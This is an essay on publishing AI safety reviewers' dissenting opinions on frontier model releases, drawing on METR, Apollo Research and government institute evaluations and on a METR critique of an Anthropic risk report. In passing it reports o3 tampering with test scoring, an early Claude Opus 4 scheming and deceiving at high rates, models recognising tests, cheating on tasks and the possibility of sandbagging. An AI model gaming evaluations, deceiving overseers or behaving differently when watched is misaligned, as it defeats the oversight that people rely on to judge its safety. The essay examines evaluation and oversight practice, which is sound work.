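# Publishing reviewers' dissenting opinions on frontier AI releases

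## Reviewers, unresolved objections and the ways to publish them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Before a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic releases a new one, it asks reviewers to judge whether the model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether its safeguards work. Some reviewers work for the company, and others come from outside testing groups or government institutes. Reviewers sometimes disagree with the company, which can release the model anyway.

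A deployment decision is the developer's decision to put a model into use, inside the company or for the public. An unresolved objection is a reviewer's disagreement that still stands at that point. If the reviewer writes out the reasons and issues them alongside the decision, they form a dissenting opinion, a practice best known from courts. AI developers have no settled way of handling dissenting opinions. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, calls public outside review an experiment because no established organisations or procedures for it exist.

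The open question is whether the public should see reviewers' unresolved objections, and if so, when and in what form. This is separate from whether an objection should stop a release, since someone can think executives should have the final say and still want the objections published.

### Who reviews a model, and who decides

Inside the companies, reviewers advise the executives who decide on releases. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. OpenAI explained when it last revised its rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, that the group then recommends to leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the framework, leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. These details may change, because OpenAI was preparing another version in August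 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk assessment and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to approve the assessment and any deployment that depends on it. They then send their decision and the internal feedback to the board and to a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. So a staff objection reaches people above the executives, but usually after the decision has been made. But if a decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve it.

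External evaluators are reviewers from outside the developer. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, listed at least nine that one developer had used. METR tested whether the developer's model could automate AI research, replicate itself or carry out sabotage. Apollo Research looked for covert and deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio covered biological risks. Two of the nine were government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

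Evaluators deliver different things depending on what the developer asked them to do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sorts the work into three forms. Some evaluators run their own tests and deliver results, with a claim about what the model can do. Others check the company's methods and deliver recommendations. Subject experts try the model on tasks from their field and fill in surveys. A survey score can inform a decision, but it seems unlikely to become a dissent unless someone also asks the expert for an opinion.

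Nearly all of this depends on companies inviting reviewers to test their models. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a model where they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by the blogger miclchen, UK AISI had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limited time and access can make evaluations less rigorous and reduce confidence in them.

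### System cards and risk reports

Outsiders learn about these reviews mostly from documents that the developer writes, such as the system card, which is released with a model and describes its tests and safeguards. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to 120 pages, Fortune (2025) reported, and headlines focused on a fictional test scenario in which the model resorted to blackmail. System cards usually just summarize an outside evaluator's findings, if they include them at all. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which surveyed the field as of December 2025, found that some cards mention outside evaluators only in the abstract and that developers sometimes do not name the evaluators they used.

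A risk report is a developer's argument about how its models might cause a catastrophe, what stands in the way, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. A new model therefore gets a system card at once but may wait months for a full risk report. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic promises a separate risk analysis. The policy institute GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomed the added transparency but noted that risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

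The risk report is related to an older kind of document, the safety case, which engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer writes it, a reviewer checks it, and someone else decides. One advantage, according to the paper, is that people can communicate more clearly about disagreements. If the argument has numbered steps, a reviewer who might otherwise report only a general unease can point to the step that fails.

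### Three different objections

A reviewer who objects to a release may mean "I had too little time or access to judge", "the evidence does not support the claim" or "do not release this". These objections call for different responses, but they are easy to confuse when made public.

Suppose a developer called Northlake releases a model called Heron. Northlake claims that Heron's filters stop a beginner from getting serious help with a biological weapon. One evaluator publishes this on the day of release:

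> We had Heron for four working days, and the filters were not ready in time for us to test them, so we cannot say whether they work.

A reader learns here that the evaluator's name in the system card is no reassurance about the filters, which matters if Northlake has been advertising outside testing. The reader learns nothing about how dangerous Heron is. Northlake can respond by giving the evaluator another two weeks, even with the model already on sale.

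Now suppose the evaluator had enough time and read Northlake's own test results:

> Northlake reports that the filters block 99 per cent of dangerous requests. That may be true, but this test does not show it, because Northlake's testers tried only simple requests and a determined person would try harder.

This objection criticizes an argument, and the filters might still be excellent. Northlake can respond by running a harder test or making a weaker claim, and an outside expert can check the criticism without access to the model. METR made this kind of objection in its 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, finding that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. That alone does not mean that the risk was high.

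The last version is the one most people imagine when they hear that a safety reviewer objected:

> Our testers got past the filters repeatedly, and the answers they received would help a beginner. We advised Northlake to delay Heron's release until it had fixed this. Northlake has decided to release Heron now.

This statement contains a finding (the filters failed), a judgement about how much the answers would help, and advice. Northlake might accept the finding but reject the advice, perhaps because it thinks similar help is available elsewhere or expects to repair the filters within days. The advice depends on weighing harm against benefit, and an evaluator who spent a week on biology may know little about the benefits.

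How strongly a reviewer's criticism of the evidence supports delaying a release depends on who carries the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues describe safety cases as starting from the assumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Under that rule, the objection that a test does not show the system is safe is already a reason to wait. If the company may release unless somebody demonstrates a danger, the same objection is only a request for better documentation.

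Reviewers' instructions also affect which objections they make. Anthropic asks its external reviewers whether a risk report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with its key claims and how the company could reduce the risks. It does not ask them for a verdict on a release, though they are free to publish other concerns. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group exists to give such a verdict. Staff are therefore probably more likely than outside evaluators to say that a model should not be released.

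### The choices in a publication rule

Any rule for publishing objections has to specify how much is published, whose name appears on it, when it is published, who can edit it first and what reply accompanies it. Where a law or a company's own policy requires publication, some of these choices have already been made.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out a range for how much to publish when evaluators work inside a company with access like that of its employees. From least to most, the options are nothing, a statement that a review took place, with its purpose and dates, a summary of the main findings, and a detailed report that adds the evidence and reasoning. Readers could mistake the bare statement for a sign that the review found no problems. A group of reviewers could also publish only its vote, such as "two of seven reviewers objected."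 A vote reveals that there was a disagreement but gives outsiders nothing to check, and they can't tell whether a reviewer objected because time ran out or because the filters had a flaw.

Publishing a reviewer's name helps readers weigh that person's expertise and interests. Anonymity protects reviewers who could lose their job or future access, but it offers little protection on a team of five, where colleagues can guess who objected. A rule could also name only the reviewer's organisation, or give the reviewer's name only to the board.

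An objection published at release reaches users while they are deciding whether to rely on the model. Delaying publication gives the developer time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. The delay can end on a fixed date or when the developer has fixed the flaw, and in the latter case the developer determines when the objection is published. An objection can also remain unpublished permanently. Under its current policy, Anthropic asks external reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a risk report, so their disagreement may appear well after the models it concerns have gone on sale.

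The power to edit probably matters most. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published require outside assessors to get written approval before publishing their work, and treat the output of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several assessors have published reports after this check. Even so, the right to withhold approval lets the developer block a review entirely. This concern about audits is not new. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto negative results.

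Redaction, the removal of specific passages, is a narrower power. Charnock and colleagues would let developers remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and would leave the evaluator in control of the rest. Canada's institute takes a similar view of what is sensitive. According to UK AISI's summary of its position, evaluators should be as open as they can about aims and methods but withhold such things as weapons-related datasets and ways around safeguards. The evaluator can then disclose, in a public redaction statement, whether anything is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it. METR (2026) did something close to this when it reviewed five redactions in an Anthropic report and judged whether the stated reason for each was accurate. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, a compromise that could bring in reluctant developers. The company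 could block the findings but would have to let the public know that the review took place. They point out that a company could use the clause on exactly the reviews that went badly.

Finally, the developer may reply. Charnock and colleagues want the company to publish a response listing which recommendations it accepts, by when, and why it declines the others. OpenAI did something similar for its open-weight gpt-oss models, recording which of its outside reviewers' suggestions it had adopted and why it had not adopted the rest. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, OpenAI's newer guidelines for training runs require another team member to write a report attacking the safety argument. The training team must respond before senior leaders, each of whom holds a veto, consider the run. The report is assigned whether or not anyone disagrees, and the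 exchange is internal and concerns training rather than release.

### What publication could achieve, and what it could cost

The basic case for publishing objections is accountability. Executives who overrule a reviewer take a risk on behalf of people who had no part in the decision. If the objection is public, those people, and the legislators and journalists who act for them, can ask the executives why they overruled it.

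Publishing a dissent also warns users. A hospital or bank choosing a model may want to know that a reviewer doubted the model's safeguards, and may then decide to wait or to add protections of its own.

Publishing a dissent with its date lets anyone check later whether the harm the reviewer feared has happened. The dissent is evidence that the harm was foreseeable if it does happen, and readers can trust that reviewer's warnings a little less next time if it never does.

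A developer that knows an objection will be published has more reason to answer it properly, perhaps by fixing the problem before release, than one that receives the objection in a private memo.

The first argument against publishing reviewers' objections is the information hazard, the risk that true information does harm by spreading. The most convincing way to show that a filter fails is to describe how to get past it, and attackers could use that description.

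A reviewer's doubts about an important product may also be market-sensitive information, meaning non-public information that would probably shift a company's share price. People who see the objection early could trade on it, and a mistaken objection could cost shareholders money before anyone corrects it.

The remaining drawback is a chilling effect, in which reviewers say or write less than they think because of who may read it or punish them for it. A safety researcher who expects a memo to become public may soften it, or raise the most serious worry only in conversation. Executives may respond by asking fewer people for their opinion. Publication could then leave decision-makers knowing less than before.

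## What outside testers disclosed at model releases in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic let several outside evaluators test new models before release in 2024 and 2025, and some of those evaluators published their findings. They usually reported the limits of their testing along with their results, such as how many days they had or which version of the model they used. They rarely objected to a release, but Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4.

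### METR's tests of OpenAI's models

METR gives a model tasks in programming and AI research and records which ones it finishes without help. The model works through a scaffold, software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. A poor scaffold can make a capable model look weak, so METR needs time to adapt the scaffold to each new model.

METR had little time to test o1-preview. It received an early version on 26 August 2024 and o1-preview itself on 3 September, according to the system card that OpenAI (2024) published with the model. Testing ended on 9 September, three days before release. The model did worse than publicly available models in METR's basic scaffold, but roughly matched the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in an adapted one. METR believed that its results understated what the model could do, because a little work had raised the score a lot and many of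 the remaining failures looked fixable. It wrote in its summary that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities. This is a serious gap because a safety decision depends on the most a model could do for a skilled user, and METR had measured only what o1-preview did in a hurried test.

For GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, METR had seven days to test an earlier checkpoint, a version saved before the final one. It ran quick experiments, and the results agreed with a selection of internal results that OpenAI shared and explained. METR thought that checking a developer's results this way was a promising approach for outside evaluators. But OpenAI's system card also includes a warning that tests on a fully trained model "only allow third parties to make limited safety assurances," which a few more days of testing would not have changed. Stronger assurances might require testing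 the model during training, or checking for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability.

METR spent longer on o3 and o4-mini, which came out in April 2025. OpenAI counted 15 days, while METR described the work as taking "only three weeks," in a line that miclchen quotes. METR again had earlier checkpoints and only part of OpenAI's internal results. This time it caught o3 tampering with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts at a task that involved making a piece of software run faster. A model that cheats on tests might also deliberately underperform to hide what it can do. METR saw no sign of deliberate underperformance in o3's outputs, but it would not necessarily be visible there, and detecting it reliably would probably require reading the model's internal reasoning.

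METR got to do that with GPT-5 a few months later. It received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release, and worked for three weeks. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning and helped METR determine that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the company's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. The public account of the o3 tests had described a gap in April, and OpenAI helped to close it by August. METR may also have asked for this privately, so publication may not have been the only reason for the change.

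OpenAI lists METR's GPT-5 report among the reports it reviewed and approved before publication, and METR disclosed the arrangement in a "Note on independence." When someone asked what had been removed, Lucas Sato of METR listed some details and exact wording from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of this "had any effect on our conclusions or tone." Sato also considered the review reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

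Sato's comment is in effect a fairly good redaction statement, but it leaves a problem with the checklist. METR's confidence rested partly on OpenAI's answers, and readers cannot see exactly what METR asked. This matters because a company can answer a narrowly worded question truthfully and reveal very little.

Readers also did not always get METR's findings in time to use them. METR dates its reports on o1-preview and GPT-5 to the day of each model's release. Its report on GPT-4o came out on 7 August 2024, twelve weeks after OpenAI launched the model, and its report on the full o1 model came out eight weeks after release.

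### What the government institutes left open

UK AISI and its US counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), jointly tested two models in late 2024. Their first joint report covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and came out on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. The institutes tested a pre-deployment version for a "limited period" and did not say how many days that was (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They expected users to find further ways to improve the model's performance and get around its safeguards.

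UK AISI withheld its biology results. The report's only sentence about this states that the institute was not publishing them "at this time." US AISI published its biology results, which came from a public set of multiple-choice questions. With software tools, the model beat human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Readers may suspect from this contrast that the British results were alarming, though UK AISI may have wanted only to protect its test questions, and the report gives no way to tell which explanation is right. A second sentence on whether the missing results changed the institute's overall view would have helped without revealing anything dangerous.

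In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on their tests of OpenAI's o1. The version they tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version and had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Staff worked around the tool and formatting problems, and o1 then solved 45 per cent of a set of public hacking challenges, compared with 35 per cent for the best comparison model. A version without these problems might have done better. The institutes declined to make any claims about other versions, including the one the public would use.

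The table brings these statements together. "Withheld" covers both what the developer kept from the evaluator and what readers did not get to see.

| Model and evaluator | Access | Version tested | Withheld | Stated effect on the conclusions | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, METR | 6 days, plus 8 earlier days with an early version | Early version, then o1-preview | None stated | "could not confidently upper-bound" capabilities | OpenAI |
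| GPT-4.5, METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | Some of OpenAI's internal results | "limited safety assurances" | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Earlier checkpoints | Some of OpenAI's internal results | "limited safety assurances" | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, METR | Three weeks | Checkpoints of gpt-5-thinking | Checklist wording, reasoning extracts, context on the interim report | Redactions had no effect on "conclusions or tone" | Sato, miclchen |
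| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), US AISI and UK AISI | "limited period" | Pre-deployment version | UK biology findings | Users "will likely discover additional techniques" | US AISI and UK AISI |
| o1, US AISI and UK AISI | "limited period" | Pre-deployment version without all safeguards | None stated | "no claims about the performance of other versions" | US AISI and UK AISI |

### Is a stated limit a dissent?

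These statements could be read as polite objections, since an evaluator that had six days to test the model and could not say how capable it was might well have thought that the company should wait.

The o1-preview case is the best evidence for this reading. The model's system card reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated it low risk for autonomy, the subject METR had tested, and that METR could not put a ceiling on the model's abilities. A reader could reasonably ask how OpenAI could be confident of a low rating when an outside specialist was not. But OpenAI had run its own tests, and in the passage about METR's tests, METR did not object to the rating and reported only how much its own evidence could support.

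It would be wrong to count METR as a dissenter on o3 because of its remarks about limits. METR wanted better evaluations, but it did not think its results showed that the model posed significant catastrophic risks. In both reports, the two government institutes asked readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release," which rules out reading them as either dissent or approval.

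Repetition makes these statements harder to interpret. The sentence about "limited safety assurances" is identical for GPT-4.5 and o3, and the institutes used nearly the same disclaimer for models from two different companies. Such wording describes the whole field, so a hospital or a bank can't use it to decide whether to worry more about one model than another. The note about o1's trouble with tools is much more useful, because it identifies a particular fault and suggests that the true score might be higher.

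A stated limit also doesn't show how it came about. The published sentence would read the same whether METR had asked OpenAI for a month with GPT-4.5 and received a week, which would have given it a grievance, or had asked for only a week. A statement of time also doesn't show what the evaluator would have advised if anyone had asked.

It seems safer to take the evaluators' statements from 2024 and 2025 at face value than to read them as veiled objections. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on companies for early access and free use of the models, so it might hold back criticism. Still, when METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found the argument inadequate, it said so directly. In that review it had a developer's argument to disagree with, whereas in the 2024 and 2025 evaluations it was mostly measuring a model.

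### Apollo's advice against an early Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 because its own staff might have blind spots. Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal by deceiving or getting around the people who oversee it. It found that the early version schemed and deceived at high rates when doing so would help it reach a goal. Apollo did not believe the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but it still concluded that "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally." Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), released with Claude Opus 4 in May, includes this advice, and Fortune (2025) reported it within days.

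Anthropic replied in the same document that its staff had seen much the same behaviour in the early version. They attributed most of it to the model being far too willing to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a business writes before users start talking. Apollo's tests rely on such instructions. When it tested GPT-4.5, for example, the system prompt told the model to pursue a particular goal at all costs. Anthropic reduced the fault before it released Claude Opus 4.

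Anthropic did not have Apollo repeat the tests on the released version. It could therefore say, correctly, that it never released the model Apollo had objected to, but nobody knew whether Apollo would have objected to the released version. According to Anthropic, the fault explained the findings "largely but not entirely." If a model deceives in test after test because it obeys bad instructions too readily, the tester is unlikely to notice a second, subtler cause that would remain after the first is fixed.

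It is unclear whether Apollo's advice was still an unresolved objection when Anthropic decided to deploy the model, because Anthropic had changed the model since Apollo tested it and Apollo had neither withdrawn nor renewed the advice. Apollo could have clarified this with a short statement on release day, even one that said only "we have not tested the released version and our advice does not cover it." A publication rule could call for such a statement whenever a model changes after reviewers report. Writing it would take almost no effort, and it would stop readers from applying an old warning to a new model or assuming that a repair had satisfied the reviewer.

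Apollo's advice nevertheless comes closer to a dissenting opinion than anything in the table. It appeared with the release, gave a reason, and was printed next to the developer's answer. The passage describes how often the model deceived and in what circumstances, which would not help an attacker much. OpenAI had already published milder advice from Apollo in the o1-preview system card. Apollo recommended basic monitoring of the model's reasoning for signs of scheming when the model worked with little supervision on high-stakes projects, such as automated AI research.

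Apollo also continued to work with Anthropic after the episode. miclchen lists it among the organisations that had early access to two later models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. This is weak evidence against a chilling effect, because Anthropic had chosen to print the advice. An evaluator that published a warning against the developer's wishes might be treated differently.

### A published abstention

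Anthropic gave Apollo one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. The model also often recognised that it was being tested. Its good behaviour in tests was therefore weak evidence, because a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. Apollo would have had to develop new experiments, which it expected to take a significant amount of time, so it "decided to not provide any formal assessment," as Anthropic (2026) reported in the model's system card.

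METR had faced a similar choice with o1-preview and published its scores with a warning. Even if those scores were too low, they showed that the model could do at least that much. Apollo, by contrast, was looking for bad behaviour, and a test in which the model behaved well would have shown very little. If Apollo had published that result with a caveat, people might well have remembered the result and forgotten the caveat. Abstaining avoids this and makes it difficult for the developer to list Apollo among the groups that examined the model and found nothing wrong.

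An abstention does not require the developer to do anything. Apollo did not advise Anthropic to wait until Apollo could finish the experiments, and Anthropic released the model ten days after supplying the second version. The abstention matters only if the developer has the burden of proof, in which case Anthropic should explain what fills the gap in its argument.

### How much time and access would be enough?

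These statements are hard to interpret partly because "early access" can mean many different things. A taxonomy published by Charnock and colleagues in January 2026 divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. Black-box access lets evaluators send the model questions and read its outputs, sometimes along with its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators examine all the internals and retrain the model to see what it can do.

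The paper then proposes access levels that combine the kind of access with the amount of information:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. It might be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model with significantly greater abilities than earlier ones.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. It suits models that represent a step change, or cases where the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation.

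Labels like these would make statements of limits easier to compare. A reader who saw "AL1, five working days" next to an evaluator's name would know to give little weight to a clean result. The labels would not show whether the evaluator was satisfied with the arrangement.

Charnock and colleagues expect longer and deeper evaluations to miss fewer dangers and produce fewer false alarms, because evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix them and run them again. These evaluations would take up developers' staff time and might delay releases. Developers would also have to trust outsiders with trade secrets and knowledge of how to get around safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think that measures common in other industries, such as confidentiality agreements and restricted accounts, can contain those risks. But sharing confidential material also gives a developer a reason to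 require approval of the evaluator's text. METR's GPT-5 evaluation, which used reasoning traces and a checklist, produced a better-supported result but also led to redactions.

The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access and treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or about 15 business days.

OpenAI set no minimum number of days when it explained its approach to outside testing in November 2025. It defended the quality of testers' access, saying it had given them models with fewer safeguards, selected internal results and, in several cases, the models' reasoning. For the gpt-oss models, outsiders reviewed its methods rather than running the experiments themselves because, OpenAI said, few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment. The point about access has some merit. An evaluator that can check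 a company's results needs less time than one that starts from nothing, as METR found with GPT-4.5, but the company chooses which results to share.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) accepts much of what METR had written about o1-preview. It argues that if a model's score is still rising as testers spend more effort, they should report it as the score for that amount of effort, not as the limit of what the model can do. It cites a UK AISI test in which allowing a model ten times as much text improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. OpenAI also wants evaluators to report how long a test ran, what it cost and which safeguards were switched on. A report that followed this advice would contain better statements of limits than most of those in the table. However, the advice only covers how to describe a short test and does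 not commit OpenAI to giving testers more time.

Access times have not grown steadily since GPT-5. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its release in September 2025, and Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice." In November, METR had two weeks of access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5. SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026.

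The models have become harder to test. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that a model can complete half the time. For GPT-4.5, the estimate was about 30 minutes. In March 2026, METR had limited time with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated at least 16 hours, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks over the years, and the wide range leaves much unknown about the newer model. Checking the results also takes people time. METR first estimated roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4, but the figure fell to about 6 after human reviewers threw out successes that came from cheating.

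Evaluators who wait until a model is on sale avoid the developer's deadline but face other limits. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes several organisations that could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 after its release in 2026. The model's filters blocked some of their test questions and sent others to a weaker model, so testers could not easily tell which model had answered. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

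## METR's published disagreements with Anthropic's risk reports

A risk report sets out the developer's reasoning, so a reviewer can disagree with it more precisely than with a set of test scores. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. METR accepted Anthropic's rating of the risk in October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026. But in May 2026 it objected to the evidence behind the rating, and in November 2026 it objected to how Anthropic had described its evidence to the public.

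In May, Anthropic could block a METR review altogether, but it let all of METR's text through. By November, it could only remove non-public information, and it removed most of the information METR had found most useful.

### The reviews of the sabotage reports

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act autonomously in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. Anthropic gave METR its drafts with and without the planned redactions, so METR could judge the passages withheld from the public. METR thought the redactions were justified on balance. Both organisations revised their texts during the review process, according to METR's (2025) summary accompanying the review.

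METR followed much the same process for a second sabotage report, about Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed the version of 11 February 2026 and then a revised one that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision, and promised another review if the final wording affected its opinions. METR had access to the five redacted passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

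### The argument METR examined in May 2026

The review of 8 May 2026 covers only the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated R&D. Automated R&D is research and development that AI does in place of people. The worry is that a model able to do researchers' jobs could speed up dangerous fields of science, or AI research itself, so much that no one could manage the results.

Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company, and from this narrow claim it concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic knows AI research better than any other field and used it as an early indicator for other fields, so it inferred that the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D in any of them was very low.

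METR thought that Anthropic was probably right to use AI research as an early indicator, but that Anthropic had not argued for this choice. A proper argument might compare models' performance with that of human experts in several sciences. METR could not make that argument itself because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

METR also objected that a model can be dangerous well before it fully automates research. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, progress could become much faster even if people still chose what to investigate. METR did not think Opus 4.6 was close to this, but the objection mattered more for later models. By November, METR and Anthropic were disagreeing about how to describe this kind of speed-up.

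### The staff survey

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because its models had become so good at most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule much out. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)," so someone who put the chance at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at zero. Sixteen such answers would show that nobody thought the replacement more likely than not, but they would not show that it was very unlikely. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent or letting people enter any percentage.

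Five people did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in the risk report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

METR criticized Anthropic for following up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If one of the other eleven had misread the question and given a reassuring answer, nobody would have corrected it. METR also noted that staff might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

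The report was also wrong about one of the five, who never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR thought an accurate account would be that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent, some of them after a follow-up, and that one did not directly answer. One response out of 16 changes little about the risk, but these responses were the main evidence, and no outsider could have found the mistake by reading the report.

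METR also criticised how Anthropic introduced the survey. The title referred to ASL-4, one of Anthropic's higher safety levels, and Anthropic told staff in the opening line that their answers were a main input for "ruling out or in" that level. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Staff who read this before answering could easily guess which answer the company expected.

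METR also doubted that staff could judge the matter accurately, even with a neutral form. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about their own work with AI. Later polls at Anthropic give this doubt some support. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR estimated that the improvement of Anthropic's models had sped up by a factor of about two. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher who codes faster may still wait weeks for a training run, but the gap shows that a staff poll is a poor measure of the whole company's progress.

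### How serious were the objections?

METR graded each objection by its effect on the report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about one of the report's claims but does not change the conclusion. A critical issue is likely to affect the conclusion. METR found no critical issues.

| METR's objection | Severity | In the updated review? |
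|---|---|---|
| Anthropic did not argue that AI research is an early indicator for other fields | Significant | Yes |
| Research could speed up dramatically without full automation | Significant | Yes |
| The lowest answer covered everything from 0 to 50 per cent | Significant | Yes |
| Staff may not judge AI's effect on their work accurately | Significant | Yes |
| Anthropic reported a missing answer as a no | Significant | No |
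| Following up with five people could push answers towards low risk | Minor | Yes |
| The survey's title and wording could do the same | Minor | Yes |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Yes |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements | Minor | No |

Grades like these make a dissent much easier to use. Readers can see immediately that METR cared more about the range of the lowest answer than about the number of people surveyed. METR also rated each claim, with separate columns for the reasoning, the information supplied and its own agreement. It agreed that the risk was very low but marked the reasoning for that claim as having significant issues.

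The scale measures how much an issue damages the report's conclusion, so a report can have no critical issues even if its argument is unsound, as long as other evidence supports the conclusion. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly on evidence that was not in the report, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 and the model's months of use without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Without outside evidence, METR wrote, it would probably have asked for much more information, and it would have graded some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough.

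The date of the objection also matters because some of the outside evidence, such as months of uneventful use, didn't exist when the model was released. With only the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. As far as METR could tell, Anthropic was right about the risk, but it had released the model without a written argument that would have convinced METR.

### Nine weeks and two versions

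Anthropic sent METR the non-public material on 6 March 2026. METR returned a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April, and shared finished texts on 27 April, eleven days before publication. The process took nine weeks, about twice the 30 days that Anthropic's current policy allows. By the end, Opus 4.6 had been on sale for three months.

Anthropic therefore knew METR's objections more than six weeks before the public did. Some of that delay was useful, because METR learned about the missing survey answer by corresponding with Anthropic. But the main objections to the survey contained nothing that would have helped an attacker, so METR could safely have published the point about the 50 per cent option in March, though it might then have had to correct other points later.

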